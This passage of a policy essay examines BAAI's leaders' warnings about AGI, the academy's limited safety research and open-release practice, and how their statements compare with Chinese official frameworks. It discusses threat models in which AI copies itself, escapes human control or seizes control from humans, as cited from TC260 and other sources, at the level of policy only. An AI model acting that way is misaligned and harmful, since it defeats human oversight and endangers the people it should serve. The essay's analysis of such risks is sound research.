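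One explanation is that people can't study a danger without the systems that pose it. The protein agent, for example, would find nothing to report in models too weak to know any biology, and researchers can't learn how to detect deception from a model that is unable to deceive. But they don't have to train the model themselves, because companies such as DeepSeek publish capable models that a laboratory can download and examine. An image and video generator like Emu3 also seems an odd model to build if the main purpose is to study loss of control.

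BAAI can also say that it is behind the leading companies, so little would change if it stopped. A rough estimate of the computation used to train its Emu3.5 model supports this. The model has 34 billion parameters and, according to its public description, *Emu3.5*, learned from more than 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, training took roughly two trillion trillion calculations, not counting any existing network that the team started from. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than ten trillion trillion, about five times as many.

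The academy's purpose of leading AI research is in tension with its leaders' warnings. In 2025 Huang asked who would recognise Beijing as an international centre of innovation "if we don't lead in thinking", according to *News & Updates* (2025) from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab. In the interview on Emu3 he said that BAAI tests routes that companies consider too uncertain, and that once a route works, companies will follow with "much larger amounts of money". Wang sees a similar division of labour, in which universities take an idea from 0 to 1, institutes like BAAI take it from 1 to 10, and companies take it from 10 to 100.

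Former BAAI staff have founded more than ten AI companies, one of which is worth over 10 billion yuan according to the People's Daily, so BAAI has more influence than the size of its own models suggests. If Huang is right about the path to AGI, as he believes, his laboratory is helping much richer laboratories get there sooner, and the defence that BAAI trails the frontier is at its weakest. His laboratory does little harm by exploring that path if he is wrong.

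The defence of open release is stronger, because outsiders need a model's parameters to examine how it works, and a company that only offers a chat service keeps them to itself. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) describes, for example, how researchers at Peking University read from a language model's internal activity what it represented different people as believing, which nobody could do by typing questions into a website. Open release also lets a small university look for faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention.

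But publishing a model gives attackers the same access as everyone else, and they can remove the developer's safeguards. The benefits probably outweigh this risk for a model that draws pictures, but they might not for one that could design a dangerous protein, and nobody could take it back once it was published. A laboratory that publishes by default therefore needs to decide in advance which results would make it keep a model private. Neither Huang nor Wang is known to have named any, and the protein agent would be a good place to start.

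### How much safety work BAAI does

BAAI doesn't seem to follow Huang's own advice to invest as much in dealing with risks as in development. Logogram judges that it "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also a state-backed institute, but Logogram credits it with one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China, so BAAI's form of organisation doesn't explain the difference.

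Concordia AI's count of publications supports the same conclusion. The organization collected papers on the safety of the most advanced models that had substantial Chinese authorship, from April 2023 to May 2024. Its monthly averages imply a total of about 130. An institution qualified as a key research group if it had one senior author with at least three of these papers. Eleven groups qualified. Those that Concordia AI discusses by name include the Shanghai laboratory and groups at Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities, but not BAAI.

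Such a count can miss some of the academy's contribution, because many BAAI scholars work there part-time and a professor may list only a university on a paper. Concordia AI also left out studies of smaller models, and its count ended two years before the protein agent appeared. The count would also exclude BAAI's part in the Beijing dialogue, which produced a set of red lines but no technical paper. These gaps suggest that the academy did some safety work, but not that it did half as much on safety as on capability.

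BAAI's papers give some idea of where its effort goes. The Emu3 preprint has a section on "aligning the model with human preferences", which in safety research usually means shaping a machine's goals or behaviour. This section describes training the model to make better pictures. Three people scored each of eight to ten outputs for looks and for how well they matched the request, and further training favoured the best over the worst. The Shanghai laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek released language models around the same period and explained how they had trained them to avoid harmful content, though Concordia AI found little in these explanations about catastrophic risks.

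Premier Li Qiang visited the academy in early 2024, giving it a chance to raise the subject at a very high level. The public material on his visit and a similar visit by China's head of economic planning contained only one brief reference to AI safety, on part of a slide that BAAI showed to Li. This can count in the academy's favor, because nobody else raised safety, or against it, because it gave the subject so little space.

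Spending figures would settle the matter better than slides or papers, but BAAI is not known to have published what it spends on safety or how many of its staff work on it. Zhang's proposed minimum of 10 per cent would not be hard for it to meet. Even if its budget were only 300 million yuan a year, a tenth of the lower end of LabIndex's estimate, that share would come to 30 million. For comparison, China's main public funder of basic science offered 3 million yuan in total for a programme on large models in which two of the six research topics concerned safety. Funding a few projects of that size under its own name would do more to answer BAAI's critics than signing another statement.

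## The warnings beside official language on development and security

The Chinese government wants AI to develop quickly and to stay under human control. BAAI's leaders often say much the same, so some of what sounds like a personal warning may be official language. Where their statements differ from that language, they are better evidence of what the speakers think.

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

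In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It expected major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence, Huang Tiejun's field, by the same date. The risks it described were mostly to jobs, privacy, law and social stability, and its remedy was "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. The Council also wanted countries to study "robot alienation" together. The plan did not define this term, which was its closest reference to machines turning on people.

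Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" (*kekong*) can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The word doesn't necessarily refer to preventing a machine from resisting its makers.

In 2021, a committee that advises the science ministry included in its ethical norms the idea that AI should always stay under human control. Sheehan considers this the first hint that worries about advanced AI were reaching policy. Xi Jinping took up the same wording in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. There, the wording is part of an instruction to research and development bodies, in a sentence that also covers explainable models and accurate data.

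China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had used more vivid language in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted by MIRI. Zeng Yi warned the same meeting about extinction, but Zhang did not do so in the passages MIRI quotes. MIRI was looking for strong statements because it wanted to show that China is willing to cooperate.

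In September 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, described the danger in more detail. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt to "seize control from humans". This resembles the 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote, which also mixed self-awareness with the ability to escape control.

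But TC260 put this risk last among the ethical ones, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. It proposed only two countermeasures for the whole group: developers should filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and AI in key sectors should have emergency controls. An emergency control might stop a faulty system at a power company, but it would do little to stop one that had already copied itself to computers abroad.

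The revised framework of September 2025 treats the problem more seriously. Its drafters could not rule out sudden leaps in intelligence that would create "risks of vying with humanity for control", according to a passage quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first, and the drafters recommend "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework is not binding, but Chinese officials can turn such guidance into standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after the framework's first version.

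Two experts who explained the revision to Chinese readers used stronger language. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote of runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote, on the website of China's internet regulator, that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. Their commentaries show what an expert can say in an official setting, but neither man spoke for the government.

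Senior leaders were vaguer in 2025. According to a summary by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January that disorderly competition between countries would turn AI into a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity should control the technology however it evolves, according to a translation by Geopolitechs (2025). The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released that day, lists safety tenth among its 13 points and doesn't mention machines escaping human control.

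Xi went further at the same conference on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known use of "loss of control" (*shikong*) about AI specifically. Xi had used the term at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

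She is less sure what he meant by it. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal described human control as including people keeping their own judgement and power as they use AI. By that standard, a society that let machines make all its decisions would lose human control even if the machines were obedient. If Xi meant this, his concern was closer to Huang's worry that people will have nothing left to do than to Zhang Hongjiang's warning of extinction.

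### What the formula permits

The standing formula *tongchou fazhan he anquan* is an instruction to officials to coordinate development and security. *Tongchou* means planning several things together. The formula rules out neglecting either aim, but it doesn't specify how much development to give up for a given reduction in risk, so two drafters who disagreed completely about that trade-off could both use the formula in their documents.

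The order of TC260's 2024 principles is more informative. The first principle includes "equal emphasis on development and security", and the second is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development in both rhetoric and practice.

*Anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", which helps keep the formula flexible. In his 2026 speech, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text uses "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's bilingual version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety".

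Scholars and policy advisers also use a Party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." He doesn't trace it to an official document on AI, so it is better evidence of how people in Chinese policy circles argue than of a rule they have to follow. The reasoning is that a country that depends on foreign chips can suddenly lose access to them. TC260 lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export restrictions among the safety risks of AI systems, so *anquan* covers both a shortage of chips and a machine that seizes control.

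Faster development eases the shortage, but makes the other problem worse if it leaves less time for checks. A supporter of the phrase could reply that an uncontrollable American system would harm China even if China had slowed its own development. That is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a poor one for racing, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. The phrase makes most sense for technologies that mainly endanger countries without them.

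At Davos, Ding used a fast car to explain how development and security fit together. China Daily reported him as saying that without control of the brakes, "we can't confidently press the accelerator". In this analogy safety makes speed possible, but taken literally, it also means that a driver with no brakes shouldn't accelerate at all. Zeng said in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. If he is right, nobody should be accelerating towards it. Ding isn't known to have drawn that conclusion, and he said that China was confident of managing AI well.

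Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that gallops with "both speed and stability". The ambassador's speech three years earlier had described a horse running wild. Xi's image suggests more control, but it does not call for AI development to slow down.

Huang's remark that people should build stronger shields and leave the spear sharp fits the official language on development and security very well, unlike his apparent support for a pause in 2023.

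### Where the two sides differ

| Subject | Officials | BAAI's leaders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Not mentioned in the texts above | Zhang said in 2024 that AI might lead to it | The leaders go further |
| Loss of control | TC260 described it in 2024; Xi wants to "forestall" it | Huang's 2021 paper described it; he later expected people to lose physical control around 2035 | The state has moved towards them |
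| Red lines | None on what AI may be able to do; Xi agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons | Huang, Zhang and Wang Zhongyuan signed five in March 2024 | The leaders go further |
| Slowing down | No request for it | Huang apparently backed a pause in 2023 but later preferred stronger defences | Huang once went further and now matches the state |
| International cooperation | Through the UN and a new body in Shanghai | Zhang called it the only way to avoid disaster, and stressed China and the United States | They agree on the need but differ on its purpose |

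The warnings and official language differ most on extinction. The nearest phrase in the 2023 initiative is that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity", which could equally describe an opportunity. The word "extinction" doesn't seem to be forbidden, since Zhang used it at a forum hosted by the State Council's research centre and the organisers printed it in Chinese. Officials have therefore tolerated the claim without adopting it.

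The November 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden is a kind of red line, but it limits what governments do with AI. It would allow a laboratory to build a system that can copy itself, which the scientists' red lines would forbid. Hinton, Yao and others called for verifiable global red lines in Shanghai in July 2025, one day before Li spoke. According to Geopolitechs, they also wanted developers to tell governments when a model reached a dangerous level of ability. The Action Plan that came out the next day calls for risk assessments, testing and shared information about threats, but not for red lines.

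Zhang and the officials mean different things by "cooperation". Zhang asked for joint work on safety, above all between the two leading countries. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and offered 30 of them a weather-warning system. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American chip controls. For officials, cooperation largely means access to technology. That access is valuable to poorer countries, but sharing weather forecasts doesn't help anyone check whether a laboratory in California or Beijing has crossed a red line.

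Ding's position was closer to Zhang's when he cited the UN's long experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model for AI. He also said, in Geopolitechs' translation, that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". That statement could support an agreement to restrain dangerous development, but he did not describe the terms of such an agreement or say who would check compliance.

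In some places the state has gone further than BAAI's leaders. The 2021 paper required a safety guarantee only before people use AGI. TC260's 2024 framework would have developers register systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning power, and require protection from design and testing onwards. The 2025 revision also warns that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer find its proposed remedy unsatisfying, since it is only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. Neither Huang nor Wang has named a kind of model that BAAI would refuse to publish.

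The state's position on jobs has also moved closer to Zhang's. The first framework only alluded to changing attitudes to employment. The second, which came 18 months after his forum speech, predicted "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor".

None of this proves that BAAI's leaders changed anyone's mind. They could have influenced officials through Gao Wen, the last author of the 2021 paper and, according to Sheehan, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Sheehan thinks warnings from elite scientists helped produce clearer official statements. But Gao described AGI as a distant possibility in July 2024, so he may not have passed on his paper's urgency.

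Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more doubtful, and judges that academic debate has had limited influence on policymaking. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group offers another explanation in the DigiChina forum. Officials could treat the safety of the most advanced models as a distant concern while Chinese models were well behind, but they can't do so as easily now that those models are approaching the frontier. On her account, officials might have shifted even without warnings from BAAI.

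### Does China have a debate about the risks?

In 2025 the US Congress heard the claim that China has no parallel debate about AI risk. If that were true, the statements by BAAI's leaders would look like isolated remarks or a performance for foreigners.

Chinese scholars discuss even extreme AI risks in Chinese. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University (not the scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang) wrote that the end point of such risk may be human extinction. In the same abstract, they used the official formula, recommending that AI's development and security be coordinated.

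Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* and proposed safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. A Fudan team led by Yang Qingfeng (2026) wrote a report on risk in an age of superintelligence for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference. Tsinghua's school of public policy translated *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* into Chinese in full.

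The scientists also disagree openly. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao called AGI distant, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Zhou Zhihua and Huang have disagreed since 2018 over whether anyone should try to build strong AI. If the scientists were all repeating an agreed message, they would probably not contradict each other in public on how soon the danger will arrive.

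People in China debate how dangerous AI is and how to make it safe, but it is much harder for them to debate whether the state should be pursuing the technology so fast. Zeng could tell a Shanghai newspaper that companies were moving too aggressively, but a scientist who publicly rejected the national goal of leading the world in AI would be taking a much greater risk.

MIRI's memo is useful evidence that officials and scientists talk about the subject, but it describes Xi's 2026 speech too strongly. It says he "warned that AI could escape human control". Xi said that measures to prevent a loss of control need constant refinement, which implies that such a loss is possible but is a milder statement. Most of the speech concerned growth, open technology and help for developing countries.

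### Conviction, standing and foreign audiences

The simplest explanation of the warnings is that the speakers believe them. Huang's record supports this best. In 2015 he was writing about machines that surpass people, and in 2021 he co-wrote the paper on AGI's dangers, before ChatGPT made the subject popular and before official frameworks mentioned AI seizing control. In June 2026 he was still working on his scale of AGI's development, in a session about neuroscience.

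BAAI's modest safety work is the main evidence that its leaders don't believe their own warnings. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people often do little about dangers they believe in, as many smokers do. Huang may also believe that machines will take over but not think this would be wholly bad.

A desire for standing among prominent scientists could also explain some of the warnings. In June 2023, when extinction from AI had suddenly become a respectable subject, BAAI hosted a full day of discussion between leading Chinese and Western researchers on the safety of advanced AI. Bringing such people together gives a laboratory prestige. Zhang made his best-known warnings the following year, when he was co-chairing a dialogue with Bengio.

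Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, reports that scientists and policymakers "nodded gravely in response" when Hinton told the 2025 conference in Shanghai that AI might threaten human survival. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks that the apparent consensus hides a paradox. Nodding commits the listeners to nothing, and it might be more awkward not to nod in that company.

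This explains Zhang's timing better than Huang's, because nobody gained much standing from writing about AGI's dangers in a Chinese engineering journal in 2021. It doesn't fully explain Zhang's either, because he had publicly shown interest in Russell's book on the control of AI by early 2022, when far fewer people would have been impressed. The two motives are also compatible, since a scientist who is truly worried will want to meet others who share the worry and may enjoy the attention too.

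Huang has said most of this in Chinese to domestic audiences, which counts against a third possibility, that the warnings are meant to make China look responsible to foreigners or to encourage rivals to slow down. A government that wanted to reassure Washington would not choose a speech on brain science at a Beijing conference, still less Huang's 2015 essay, in which he hoped that people would merge with machines.

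Zhang's 2024 forum speech is a harder case, because the event was meant to show foreign executives that China was open. Sheehan and Singer also had to judge whether the 2025 framework was meant for foreigners, as its official English translation suggested. They concluded that it was mainly for a domestic audience, because it came out at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN a week later, and because the first version had already led to Chinese standards.

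By the same tests, Zhang's speech seems aimed more at foreigners. It had an official English version and an audience full of foreign chief executives, and no Chinese rule is known to have followed from it. But the English version is weaker than the Chinese on red lines, and one would expect the reverse if the aim was to impress foreigners. Zhang also warned of extinction on the Beijing panel that month, so he was evidently willing to give that warning to a Chinese audience.

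Zhang may have meant every word, even if the organisers gave him the platform because a worried Chinese scientist reassures foreign guests. The China Development Research Foundation invited him back in March 2025 for a panel on inclusive AI with the heads of KPMG and Bain. That subject suited the forum's economic purpose better than extinction had. The setting is therefore evidence of what the organisers found useful, but much weaker evidence of whether Zhang was sincere.

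The best explanation for Huang's statements is therefore that he believed them. Belief seems to be part of the reason Zhang spoke too, but his own standing and his hosts' interests probably affected where and when he did.

### What political limits do to the evidence

All these judgements depend on what people in China feel able to say. In the 2017 plan's section on "public opinion guidance", the State Council wanted the media to make the healthy development of AI "a consensus in all of society", and it wanted a timely response to any social, theoretical or legal challenges. A scientist could discuss risks under that instruction, particularly if he called for healthier development, but would find it harder to call for less development.

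Where political limits discourage directors from speaking, their silence is therefore poor evidence of what they want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all laboratory directors privately want a slowdown. If 80 per cent of those who want one would say so in a country with few limits, a silent director there has only about a 17 per cent chance of wanting one. If political limits mean that only 10 per cent would speak, the chance is about 47 per cent, close to the original 50 per cent.

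Huang's move from supporting a pause to supporting stronger defences fitted the official formula. His published words are consistent with a change of mind, but also with his keeping the same opinion and choosing a safer way to express it.

Statements that repeat official language are almost as uninformative, because people make them whether they believe them or not. A BAAI leader reveals more about his views by signing a ban on certain kinds of self-improvement or saying that AI might kill everyone than by saying he wants AI to be controllable, since neither is part of official language. Even then, someone in authority may have indicated that the subject was welcome.

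Officials are also limited in what they can say publicly. A vice-premier who spoke of extinction would alarm the public and raise the question of why the state was funding the technology. Leaders may discuss extinction in private even though the official texts don't use the word. Arcesati points out that outsiders see only summaries of the Politburo's study sessions.

The limits also change over time, which affects the value of each warning as evidence. TC260 had not yet listed the risk that an AI might seize control from people when Huang and his co-authors predicted disaster by default in 2021, or when Zhang spoke of extinction in March 2024. Since July 2026, a laboratory director who warns about loss of control has been repeating a concern of the head of state, so the same warning now takes less courage and reveals less about the speaker. A public request to delay a particular Chinese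 model would reveal much more.
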